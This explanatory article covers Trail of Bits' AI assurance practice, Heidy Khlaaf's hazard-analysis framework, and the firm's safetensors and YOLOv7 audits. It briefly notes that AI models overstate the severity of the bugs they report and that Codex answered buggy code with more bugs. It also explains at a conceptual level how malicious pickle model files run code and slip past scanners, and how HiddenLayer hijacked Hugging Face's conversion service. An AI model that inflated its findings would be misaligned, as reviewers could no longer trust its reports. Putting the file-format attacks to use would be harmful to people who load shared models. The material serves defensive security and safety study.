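# Trail of Bits' AI assurance practice under Dan Guido

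## How Dan Guido's security firm came to assess AI systems

Trail of Bits is a security research and consulting firm in New York. Companies and governments hire it to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and it gives away many of the tools its consultants build in the process. Dan Guido co-founded the firm in 2012 and still runs it. His author page at the security newsletter tl;dr sec, *Dan Guido*, lists him as co-founder and chief executive. By his count, the firm had about 150 people in 2026. Trail of Bits' *full content index* lists AI as one of seven lines of business, along with cryptography, blockchain code and application security.

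Trail of Bits had worked on machine learning for about two years before it sold AI reviews as a separate practice. In 2021 it published research on unsafe model files, along with Fickling, a tool that inspects pickle files. These files are commonly used to store trained models, but they can also carry hidden programs. In August 2021, an intern wrote on the firm's blog about PrivacyRaven, a tool that tests deep-learning systems against privacy attacks.

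### The launch in March 2023

Trail of Bits opened the practice in March 2023 with a blog post, *We need a new way to measure AI security*. ChatGPT was less than four months old, and the firm complained that people were already trying to "shoehorn" language models into products the models might not suit. The firm also thought other groups' efforts to map and reduce the risks had fallen short because they applied measures from older kinds of engineering to AI with too little adjustment.

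Trail of Bits wrote that AI developers were treating requirements engineering (writing down what a system should do, and checking that it does it) as a safety measure, although requirements and safety are often at odds. To give an example that is not the firm's own, a chatbot specified to always give a useful answer meets its specification when it answers a medical question it should have turned away. The firm also thought that risk assessment from hardware safety carried over badly to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick because hardware parts wear out at measurable rates, but a design flaw is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions come up. The firm wanted much more effort to go into finding such flaws.

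The firm also objected to people using "safety" and "security" interchangeably. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or its surroundings. A hospital pump that delivers ten times the right dose because a programmer misplaced a decimal point is unsafe even if nobody attacks it. Security means protecting a system and its data from adversaries, such as a thief who copies patient records off the pump without changing any doses. The two can overlap, since an attacker might also change the dose, but an engineer who looks only for attackers will miss accidental errors like the misplaced decimal point.

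Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system meets stated safety or security claims. A hospital pump might be perfectly safe and still lack assurance if nobody has shown why a hospital should trust it. Calling a general-purpose chatbot safe means almost nothing until someone adds what it is safe for, and the firm blamed this lack of boundaries for the trouble people had in assessing such models. Its remedy was the Operational Design Domain (ODD), a description of the specific conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. Makers of self-driving cars already used the idea, and a paper from the new team extended it to AI systems in general.

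The firm promised a framework that auditors and developers could use on any AI system, and benchmarks for measuring the cybersecurity skills of new models. It also wrote that the right techniques already existed and only needed adapting. The programme was modest for a post with such a title, and probably sensible. The post was also an advertisement, in which the firm promised to counter the "marketing hype" around AI and invited customers to get in touch.

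The benchmark promise led to government work fairly soon. Trail of Bits reported, in slides for a briefing at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, that it had built a framework for evaluating the offensive cyber skills of language models and was using it in a national security risk assessment for the British government's AI Taskforce. In July 2023 Guido told a technology committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US derivatives markets, that AI could fundamentally change the balance between attack and defence, and that the field needed benchmarks focused on security.

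### Heidy Khlaaf

Guido's firm knew security and relied on Heidy Khlaaf, the engineering director who led the new practice, for expertise in safety. Her background explains much of the launch post's criticism of loose terms. Her doctorate, from University College London, was in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. According to GitHub's *Leader spotlight* (2019), she was then working at the consultancy Adelard, where she checked the software of nuclear power plants, avionics and medical devices.

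According to her biography at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, she has led audits under IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Such audits contribute to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate. Nuclear and railway regulators are used to reading safety cases, but most AI developers in 2023 weren't used to writing them.

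She had also worked at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code, and developed a method for judging a model's performance against a risk assessment drawn from several disciplines. The biography calls the method "a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but this is an employer's praise and may be overstated.

Khlaaf's team at Trail of Bits was small. The IARPA slides list two colleagues, principal researcher Michael Brown and senior research engineer Kelly Kaoudis. The slides describe the team's mission as identifying and classifying how AI models fail, and the new hazards to the pipelines that produce them, in "mission-critical" applications. Trail of Bits lists four blog posts under Khlaaf's name. Two respond to US government requests for comment on AI policy, one reports an audit of a computer vision program, and the last, from January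 2024, discloses a flaw in graphics chips.

She left the firm between March 2024 and August 2025. Best of AI's *Women in AI* (2024), a summary of a TechCrunch profile, places her there on 10 March 2024. By 28 August 2025 the AI Now Institute was announcing an honour for her as its own chief AI scientist. She held that post in November 2026, when she told WIRED that risk assessment was an existing field with its own rigorous standards and methods, according to AI Now Institute's *Press* page. Her position has hardly changed since the launch post. In September 2026, after a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, AI Now Institute quoted her view that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the attack well before it reached the company's data. Much of her other recent work concerns the unreliability of military AI.

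### How a paid audit works

Most of what the firm sells is audits. The client and the firm first negotiate the scope, meaning which code or which parts of a system the reviewers will examine, and the time, counted in person-weeks (one specialist working for one week). The reviewers then read the code, run automated tools over it and try to break it. They stop when the time is up, whether or not they believe they have found everything. A reader therefore needs to know the scope and the hours to tell whether a short list of findings means that the code is good or that the audit was brief.

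Each finding is rated for severity, which measures how much damage the flaw could do, and difficulty, which measures how hard it would be to exploit. Customers need both ratings to decide what to fix first. A flaw that gives an attacker control of the entire machine, but only if they already have the administrator's password, is severe but difficult to exploit. It can probably wait until after a milder flaw that anyone on the internet could exploit. According to *AI/ML Security*, Trail of Bits' service page for the practice, every finding also comes with an exploit scenario, a short description of how an attack would work. Customers also get advice on changing how they develop software to prevent similar bugs, and the auditors test the fixes.

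Audit reports go to the client, who may keep them private. Some of the firm's work is also done under legal privilege, as Guido mentions in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, a written version of a talk he gave in 2026. This makes the practice hard to judge from outside. The firm says "We publish everything" on its service page, but counts only two public AI engagements there: safetensors, a file format for AI models, in March 2023, and YOLOv7, a program that recognises objects in images, in October 2023. Together they took six person-weeks. The count is too low, since Hugging Face also paid for an audit of Gradio 5, a library for building web interfaces, and the firm's blog links to the full report. Even so, a handful of public reports in nearly four years is limited evidence, and it covers only the audits that somebody was willing to publish.

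Guido doubts that the arrangement will last in its present form. He writes that consultants bill for time on the assumption that it roughly tracks expertise, and that this assumption fails once AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) help some auditors outperform others by orders of magnitude. In March 2026, he expected scoping, pricing and reports to be open to change within a year.

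### What the practice sells in 2026

One of the four services listed on the service page is a pipeline assessment, which covers a model's training data, the software that builds and delivers it, and the graphics processors it runs on. The reviewers ask where the data came from and who could read or alter the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, at any stage. An attacker who reaches the parameters can degrade or steal the model without access to the finished product.

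For an AI risk assessment, the firm draws up a threat model describing who might attack the system, through which parts, and to what effect. It also analyses the system's operational design domain, works through scenarios in which the system could fail at its job, and reviews any risk framework the client already follows. This service is the closest to Khlaaf's original programme, and the firm has continued to offer it since she left.

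Model capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially in attacking and defending computers. The firm compares the model with human experts, the best existing tools, and novices assisted by AI. It includes novices because a model that adds little to an expert's skill might still turn a beginner into a competent attacker, a worry the firm had already raised on its IARPA slides. The remaining service is training, with courses on how AI systems fail, attacks on models and their data, and how to reduce the risks.

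The slides used the name "ML Assurance Practice", and the page is now headed "AI/ML Security". Three of the four services would be familiar to any security consultant, and safety in the engineer's sense appears mainly in the risk assessment and part of the training, so the change may be more than a new label.

### AI as an auditing tool

While Trail of Bits was learning to audit AI, it was also trying to use AI in its audits, though the first results were poor. The firm's *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023) describes Toucan, a four-month pilot that used Codex to look for flaws in blockchain programs. In a test on longer programs, Toucan reported 15 possible changes of ownership, four of them false. In another test, on arithmetic errors, half of its 12 reports were false. Both models failed an assessment the firm sometimes gives job applicants, though GPT-4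 did better than Codex. The firm warned that none of these tests were rigorous science.

By August 2025 the firm's own system, Buttercup, had taken second place and $3 million in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The rules forbade any human help. Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities in open-source software and patched 19, according to Trail of Bits (2025).

Guido's claims had grown much larger by 2026. In the version of *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)* (2026) that he gave at the AI Council conference, he reported that on some engagements his auditors had gone from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. These are the firm's own figures, and they don't measure how serious the bugs were. He also said that when a leading AI lab sent the firm bugs it had already screened as serious, fewer than half passed his staff's checks. He said models overstate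 severity, so the scarce skill is now judging which bugs an attacker could really use. He has a commercial interest in this claim because his firm sells that skill, but the rejected bugs do support it.

A bug count is a poor measure of assurance. Dahlgren (2026) gives a better example from the same firm in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*. Before an audit of the Miden virtual machine, which runs blockchain programs, his team had agents spend six months building analysis tools and a mathematical model of the machine. The tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. The model yielded 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of the code were correct.

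## Khlaaf's framework for assessing the risks of AI systems

Khlaaf (2023) set out the full argument behind the launch post in the thirty-page *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She criticized how AI developers used the word "safety" and proposed a procedure for auditors to follow. The procedure built on her earlier work at OpenAI, where she helped design a hazard analysis for Codex. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the main findings of that analysis, and Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, explained how to carry one out.

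### Why alignment is not safety

AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment, or making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf thinks this is a category mistake. People's values are part of what they want from a system, so an engineer would treat respecting those values as a requirement, like speed or accuracy. Safety engineers assume the system meets its requirements and ask who might still get hurt.

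Her example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. The car can meet this requirement and still cut in front of somebody. Under the matching safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Refining the instruction about lanes would not produce that rule, because it comes from thinking about collisions.

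Khlaaf also distinguishes three terms that AI papers tend to confuse. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, and a risk is a hazard weighed by how likely and how severe the harm is. A threat, in security, is an event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and some threats are also hazards.

Failure is also distinct from harm, because a system can fail harmlessly or do harm while working properly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives an example of each. A weather model can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, since pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A very accurate face recognition system can help a malicious owner persecute people.

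### The methods she rejects

The launch post's criticism of hardware methods mostly concerned Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA). An analyst using FMEA lists the ways each part of a machine or step of a process could fail. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to set its priority. Like the launch post, Khlaaf objects that software flaws, unlike worn parts, have no measurable failure rate. She adds that an analyst who examines parts one at a time will miss failures that arise between them.

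Later that year Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried FMEA on image generators anyway. They examined six steps a developer takes to filter training data and found 22 ways the filtering could go wrong. Twelve had clear social or ethical consequences, although FMEA includes no instruction to look for any. One problem that had received little public discussion was that a filter for removing foreign-language text may also remove new English words. These words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished model may serve artists from those groups badly. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

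This is decent evidence against rejecting FMEA outright. FMEA seems to help people imagine failures, at least in a process that people designed step by step. The evidence doesn't address Khlaaf's complaint about likelihoods, which were still the analysts' own estimates. She had in any case accepted FMEA for checking hardware components, and by 2025 she was defending it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) listed it among the established safety activities that AI labs were wrong to replace with "red-teaming".

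Khlaaf objects that security methods protect a system from the world, when the worry about AI is usually that the system will harm the world. Threat-scoring schemes such as DREAD and CVSS rank individual vulnerabilities, and she also considers some of the scores subjective. She objects to AI developers borrowing the term "red teaming" from security, where a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then updating the model, which she would call stress testing. She still wants threat modelling as one part of a safety assessment, since attackers can cause harm too.

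System safety engineering is the discipline used to make aircraft and nuclear plants safe. Its practitioners analyse the hazards of a whole system, decide how much risk to tolerate, and add safety functions to bring the risk down to that level. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL), a limit on how often it may fail when needed. In Khlaaf and West's table, a SIL 1 function may fail at most once in ten times and a SIL 4 function at most once in ten thousand.

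Software engineers can't show by measurement that a system meets such a target, so they work towards it with increasingly rigorous methods of design and checking. Khlaaf admits that many of those methods don't work on machine learning, because engineers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

### The procedure

Khlaaf's answer is to narrow the question by defining an Operational Design Domain (ODD). For a self-driving car, this might be motorways in clear weather. For AI systems in general, Khlaaf describes the domain under five headings:

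- Application: the field of use, with 17 examples such as human health, law and finance.
- Users: everyone involved, including the people whose data trained the model and the workers who labelled it.
- Vector: the part of the system through which harm could come, such as the training data, the model or the interface.
- Protected characteristics: race, age, disability and other grounds of discrimination.
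- Assets: what the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power.

The assessors choose an application and a level of detail, such as the system's architecture or its source code. They then work through the entries under the other headings and ask what hazards could arise from their interaction. For each hazard they record a source, a trigger and the likely effects.

Next, the assessors rate the hazard. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) through 2 (critical, such as a serious error affecting many people) and 3 (major, such as an injury to a few) to 4 (minor, with no long-term harm). Frequency runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together they form the Hazard Risk Index, so 2B means critical and probable. The assessors then propose mitigations, which become safety requirements, and rate the hazard again. They repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

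Khlaaf's 2023 paper has the grid of ratings but no rule for acting on them. The OpenAI framework by Khlaaf and colleagues does have one:

| Frequency | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Management review |
| B Probable | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior decision | Management review |
| C Occasional | Stop and fix | Senior decision | Senior decision | Accept |
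| D Remote | Senior decision | Senior decision | Management review | Accept |
| E Improbable | Management review | Management review | Management review | Accept |

### A skin cancer classifier

Khlaaf's main example is a neural network that recognises skin cancer, trained on data that under-represents some groups. The trigger is somebody using it on non-white skin. The assessor enters human health, end user, training data, race and data under the five headings. The classifier is then likely to miss a cancer or call it benign. Khlaaf rates this 2B, which under the OpenAI rules means the developer must stop and fix it.

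She leaves the columns for mitigation and the second rating blank. A developer might collect more images of darker skin, retrain the classifier and measure how many cancers it misses in each group. If that made the hazard remote, the new rating would be 2D, and senior managers would have to decide whether to accept it. The developer could also limit the product to the skin tones the data covers. This would prevent some wrong diagnoses but deny the tool to the patients it already served worst.

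Even the first rating is debatable. A missed melanoma can kill, and a death is a 1 on Khlaaf's own scale.

In one of her two other entries, a calculation in a self-driving car produces an invalid number, which reaches the speed limit setting and makes the car accelerate out of control. In the other, a worker who labels hateful text suffers lasting mental harm. An assessor who tested only the finished model's answers would probably miss both.

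The framework takes time to apply. Khlaaf wants assessors to consider every category, including those that don't look risky, and they have to start again for each new application. For one application, the top-level entries under the other four headings give 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations, which would take 106 hours at a minute each, or more than two and a half person-weeks. Khlaaf doesn't ask for a written entry for every combination, and many would be duplicates or nonsense.

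The headings also serve a different purpose from a car's ODD. "Motorway, clear weather" sets limits that a driver can recognise, whereas Khlaaf's lists are mostly reminders of who or what might be harmed, and how. The skin cancer entry doesn't specify which cameras, clinics or skin tones the classifier can handle, which is what a hospital would most want to know. Khlaaf invites assessors to add their own categories, and they would have to do so to cover these conditions.

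### Advice to the US government

Trail of Bits made the same case to two US agencies in 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, Khlaaf answered that an audit should test a claim about a specific use, such as "This classifier misses at most one melanoma in twenty, on any skin tone, in photographs from our clinics". A benchmark score can be evidence for a claim but can't replace it. She also wanted independent auditors, and wanted lawmakers and regulators to help decide how much risk is acceptable, because otherwise the companies selling the systems would decide by default.

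In *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, a reply to the White House science office, Brown and Khlaaf added that a claim must be precise enough for evidence to refute it. They recommended safety cases, which the US Food and Drug Administration already requires from makers of infusion pumps. They opposed a general licence for AI, arguing that AI systems are software and that such a scheme would cover much ordinary software too. They preferred to leave most rules to each industry's regulators, and thought the full process too rigorous for AI that is not mission-critical. Trail of Bits sells independent assessments and could benefit from this advice, although much of the market would not need to buy one if AI that is not mission-critical were exempt.

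Three years later, the makers of the most capable models had adopted the vocabulary faster than the practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety policies. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that the most capable models still lacked the industry standards from which other engineers derive safety requirements. They also criticized research on AI safety cases for concentrating on tests shortly before release, whereas an aerospace engineer would also have to justify decisions made throughout development. Railways have moved further, with a German specification from 2025 that defines ODDs for AI, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

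### The missing likelihoods

The framework's biggest weakness is that every rating depends on the likelihood of a hazard, which Khlaaf calls "beyond the scope of this paper". Her paper rates a language model that produces biased text as critical and occasional, or 2C. A year earlier, Khlaaf and colleagues had rated nearly the same hazard in Codex 2B. Under their rules, 2B stops the product and 2C sends it to senior management. "Occasional" covers anything from one in a thousand to one in ten, but Khlaaf doesn't say one in a thousand of what. A critic could call her ratings subjective, as she had called threat scores.

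The OpenAI team partly solved this by testing the model before rating it. Codex did poorly on tasks that involved four or more related variables and could only write small, tightly specified pieces of code. The team therefore judged it improbable that anyone could use it to build an aerospace or weapons system, and rated that hazard 1E. The rating may not hold for the next model, so they also called for continuous testing. Testing the model alone also can't show how often patients will be harmed, because that depends partly on whether a doctor checks the result.

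Some safety engineers would rely less on likelihoods. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that probabilistic methods can't guarantee safety. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), maps who controls what in a system and looks for instructions that could be wrong, missing or late. Rismani and colleagues tried it on the same data filtering and found problems in how people coordinate as well as in the filters. For example, the ethics team might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Khlaaf recommends STPA as a supplement, but it probably deserves a larger role because it doesn't depend on likelihoods, which nobody knows.

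### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf's later work focuses on how much risk to tolerate. Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of both measuring the risks and deciding which to accept. They also accuse them of "safety revisionism", which means keeping terms like "safety case" while changing what the terms require.

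The point about democracy is strong, but a limit only helps if somebody can tell whether a system stays within it. Without usable likelihoods, nobody can show that a general-purpose model meets a target like Starr's. Khlaaf and West insist that such models meet the same standards as everything else in critical systems. In practice, that would keep many of these models out for now, which is a reasonable default for weapons and reactors.

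Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason to study those failures separately, but their position is harder to defend where the alternative is a fallible person. A patient with no dermatologist nearby would still want to know whether a diagnostic classifier does better than the care available, and Khlaaf and West's argument does not answer that question.

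### Models without a fixed purpose

Unlike a skin cancer classifier, a general-purpose model has no single intended use, because its buyers decide what to do with it. Khlaaf responds by comparing AI to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular rules, not "generic" vehicles. Assessors can therefore evaluate a model for one intended use at a time, without first evaluating it for every conceivable task.

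Khlaaf is right about what an auditor can certify, and her comparison with aircraft leaves much of the work to whoever deploys the model, who at least knows what it is for. But an airliner's purpose can't change mid-flight, while a customer may well persuade a bank's chatbot to give medical advice. An AI system therefore needs something to keep it within its operational design domain (ODD), as well as a written definition of that domain.

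*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is an attempt to do this for AI agents. It lists 52 possible uses in finance and treats the list as unfinished. An agent should notice when a request falls outside its assessed use and then stop, refuse or pass it on. For example, a market research agent should refuse to take part in margin calls, in which a broker demands more money from an investor. The weakness is that an agent that misunderstands a request may also misjudge whether it is within bounds. Limits in the surrounding software, such as giving the research agent no access to trading accounts, seem more dependable.

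Experts also have to know which conditions to write down. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, observe that the descriptions in recent safety standards rest on human understanding of how conditions vary. A model may fail because of a difference that no person would think to list. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) offers a way to derive the boundary of the operating conditions from data instead, though the result can only be as good as the data.

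Dobbe draws a harsher conclusion and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many critical tasks, he would build simpler systems that engineers can analyse.

### Misalignment as a hazard

Alignment researchers can easily answer Khlaaf's opening argument by pointing out that a system pursuing goals nobody intended is itself a hazard. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, treat it as well established that a badly specified goal is a hazard. Khlaaf had accepted this at OpenAI. The framework she and her colleagues wrote there lists alignment among its sources of hazards, and rates Codex's tendency to respond to buggy code with more bugs as 2B. Her procedure can therefore handle misalignment, even though her 2023 paper makes alignment sound like a matter for other researchers.

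Some alignment researchers already distinguish alignment from safety, as Khlaaf wanted, and agree with her that alignment doesn't guarantee safety. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) defines an aligned system as one that tries to do what its developer intends, and a safe system as one that is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. A developer with bad intentions could use alignment to make a system more dangerous. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that agents trained for alignment can still do harm collectively. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats Khlaaf's criticism that measures of value alignment are subjective.

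The remaining disagreement is about the worst cases. Khlaaf's severity scale stops at death, so one death and a million deaths both score 1. If the assessors think a catastrophe improbable, it is rated 1E, which the OpenAI rules accept after a management review. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to make the severity infinite, so multiplying it by a likelihood doesn't help. They instead use a rule from British safety law that requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Khlaaf and West regard existential risks from AI as speculative, so this gap is unlikely to trouble them, but anyone who takes those risks seriously would need a scale with levels above a single death.

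## Two audits of machine learning software: safetensors and YOLOv7

Khlaaf worked on both audits that Trail of Bits published in 2023, one of the safetensors file format and the other of the YOLOv7 object detector. Both dealt partly with the dangers of pickle, the format most people then used to save their models.

### Why opening a model can be dangerous

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, and sharing it requires saving them in a file. Python, the main language of machine learning, has a built-in tool called pickle that can save almost any Python object. That flexibility made pickle popular, and PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building models, relies on it.

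A pickle file is a small program, according to Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021). Python loads the file by running its instructions in order on a simple simulated computer called the Pickle Machine. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but one instruction (GLOBAL) fetches a Python function by name, and another (REDUCE) runs it with inputs taken from the file. These instructions are normally used to rebuild the model, but an attacker can write a file that uses them to fetch and run the function that executes operating system commands. This gives the attacker arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program they choose on the victim's machine.

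The victim may not notice, because the file can steal passwords and then load the model as usual. It can also tamper with the model, perhaps only at certain times of day or on computers in one country. In January 2021 the firm reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers, who said they would consider adding warnings but left users to judge which models to trust.

Fickling, which the firm released that March, analyzes a pickle file's instructions without running them. It translates them into ordinary Python so an analyst can see, for example, that a supposed image classifier also sends files to a third party. It also flags suspicious code automatically, though the original version came with a warning that a file it passed might still be unsafe.

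In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits describes a stricter approach. Other scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but Python has too many libraries for such a list to be complete. Trail of Bits demonstrated the problem by uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face, whose scanners missed it. The new version of Fickling blocks every import except those on a list of safe ones, which the engineers compiled from 3,000 files in popular repositories. In the firm's own test, it caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The engineers had made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones, so the perfect score is less persuasive than the design, which can stop an attack nobody has seen before as long as every import on the list is harmless.

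Strict lists also block some legitimate models. PyTorch now uses a similar loader by default, and *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested that loader's rules on 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. About 15% contained at least one model that the loader would block. Some library developers turn the protection off so that their users' models will load.

A scanner also has to interpret a file exactly as Python will. In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) fed randomly generated pickle files to Python's three built-in pickle readers and found 14 differences in how the readers interpreted them. An attacker could use four of these to get a malicious file past scanners like those on Hugging Face. Since 2021, Trail of Bits has advised developers to avoid pickle if they can.

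### What safetensors changes

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer format. Each file begins with the length of its header. The header lists the name, shape and position of each of the model's tensors, which are the grids of numbers that hold what it has learned. The numbers themselves come next. The file contains no instructions for the computer to run. It doesn't contain the design of the network either, so a user has to get that elsewhere, usually from a software library.

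EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library in a joint project with Hugging Face and Stability AI, which makes image generators. Two consultants spent a week on the review in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings, with three rated medium severity, three low, three informational and one left unrated.

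The most notable flaw let an attacker make a polyglot, a single file that is valid in two formats. The library checked that the tensors followed one another without gaps, but it didn't check that the file ended after the last one. An attacker could add a second model in another format, such as the one the Keras library uses. A company might inspect the harmless safetensors model and then deploy the other one if its production software read the file as a Keras model. The auditors published their report as a polyglot that opens as a PDF and is also a ZIP archive containing four sample polyglots.

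Another flaw was that the library calculated how much space a tensor needed by multiplying its dimensions, without checking whether the result was too large for the computer to store. On a 64-bit machine, for example, a tensor of 2³² by 2³² numbers has 2⁶⁴ entries, one more than the largest whole number the machine can hold, so the count wraps round to zero. An attacker could use this to make the library accept an impossible tensor, and the program would crash when it later tried to read the data.

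The header was also a problem because it uses JSON, a common text format whose rules don't specify what to do when the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such files, but Python's own JSON reader keeps the last entry and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first, so one file could load as different models in different programs. The auditors recommended replacing JSON with a custom format in the long run. Trail of Bits had itself suggested JSON in 2021 as a safer way to store models, and it is safer in that it can't run code.

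By the end of April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings to the auditors' satisfaction. The library now rejected files with extra data at the end and checked its arithmetic. For the duplicate names, Hugging Face improved the documentation and kept JSON. It also banned empty tensors, but had to reverse the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them legitimately.

The sponsors announced the results in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Hugging Face would install safetensors automatically with Transformers, its main library for using models, and planned to make it the default format for saving models within a few months. All three organisations intended to adopt it as their default. The auditors had been less confident than the title suggests and had written of "significant flaws", although Hugging Face had fixed the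 worst of them by the time of the announcement. The sponsors also acknowledged that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

They added that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This was true of the library, but the auditors' unrated finding was that a script supplied with it could run an attacker's code.

### The attack on the conversion service

The script converts old PyTorch models to safetensors, which requires opening the pickle file. It did so without restrictions, so a malicious model could take over the machine doing the conversion. The auditors couldn't rate the flaw because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its website. The website's conversion tool was probably already in use. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) dates its first recorded conversion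 to November 2022.

The auditors advised Hugging Face to warn users for the time being and eventually to restrict the loader or remove the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

In February 2024 the AI security company HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that the danger remained. Its researchers reported that the website's conversion service ran the same script. The warning could protect somebody running the script by hand, but not a service that accepted models from strangers. By submitting a malicious model, they ran their own code inside the service. They could have stolen the credentials of the bot that offers converted models to their owners, then used its trusted name to propose harmful changes to any repository on the site. They could also have tampered with other people's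 models during conversion.

HiddenLayer stopped before taking the credentials and reported the problem to Hugging Face before publishing. It said it found no sign of tampering in one popular Google model that included a change from the bot, but it asked whether someone might already have compromised the service. HiddenLayer sells protection against this kind of attack, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but the bot had made more than 42,000 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had both accepted some of them.

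HiddenLayer still considers the safetensors format safe. The failure was in the conversion service, and the auditors had identified its cause eleven months earlier. But they were too lenient in accepting a warning as the fix, at least for a script that might run unattended. Casey and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face released a safer version of the tool in March 2024, because the number of conversions jumped, but they found no firm evidence.

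Much of the move to safetensors depended on the service. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories created before the format existed. Of the 418 updates that added safetensors files, 95.7% were accepted proposals from the bot. Nearly all the repositories that adopted the format also kept their old PyTorch files, so a user could still open the unsafe version. Two years after the audit, safetensors was well established but hadn't displaced pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month.

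### YOLOv7 and its threats

Programs in the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family find objects in an image, such as cars and pedestrians, by passing the image through a neural network once, which makes them fast enough for live video. Researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released YOLOv7 in 2022. People soon began using it commercially, and by the time of the audit developers had copied its code into more than 3,000 derivative projects.

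Trail of Bits audited YOLOv7 on its own initiative, choosing it because it was popular and used in critical systems. The work took four person-weeks in May and June 2023. Two consultants spent half of that time on a threat model, and two others spent the rest reviewing the code.

*YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) first traces how data moves through the system, from images on the internet to the finished detector. It then considers who might interfere at each point, including users, suppliers of data or software, and intruders on the network. Of the 13 threat scenarios in the full report (the firm's blog post counts 12), six involve tampering with the data, three involve taking over the computer, and four involve attacking YOLOv7 itself. In one scenario, the address of a website that supplied some of the training images expires. An attacker buys the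 address and puts up different pictures, and the next person to assemble the dataset downloads them.

Khlaaf was on the team, but the team based the threat model on a quick method from Mozilla and draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, rather than on the framework she published the same year. Her framework starts with a particular application, and the team deliberately didn't choose one. The scenarios therefore apply to almost any use of YOLOv7, but they can't show how serious an attack would be in a car or a factory.

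The reviewers used the scenarios to decide which code to read most closely, such as the parts that download datasets and read configuration files. They reported 12 findings: five of high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. (The blog post gives different totals.) All five high-severity flaws could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, and one was the use of pickle. The reviewers rated all five difficult to exploit because the attacker would first need to get a malicious file or command to the victim. Most of the safetensors flaws were easy to exploit but less damaging.

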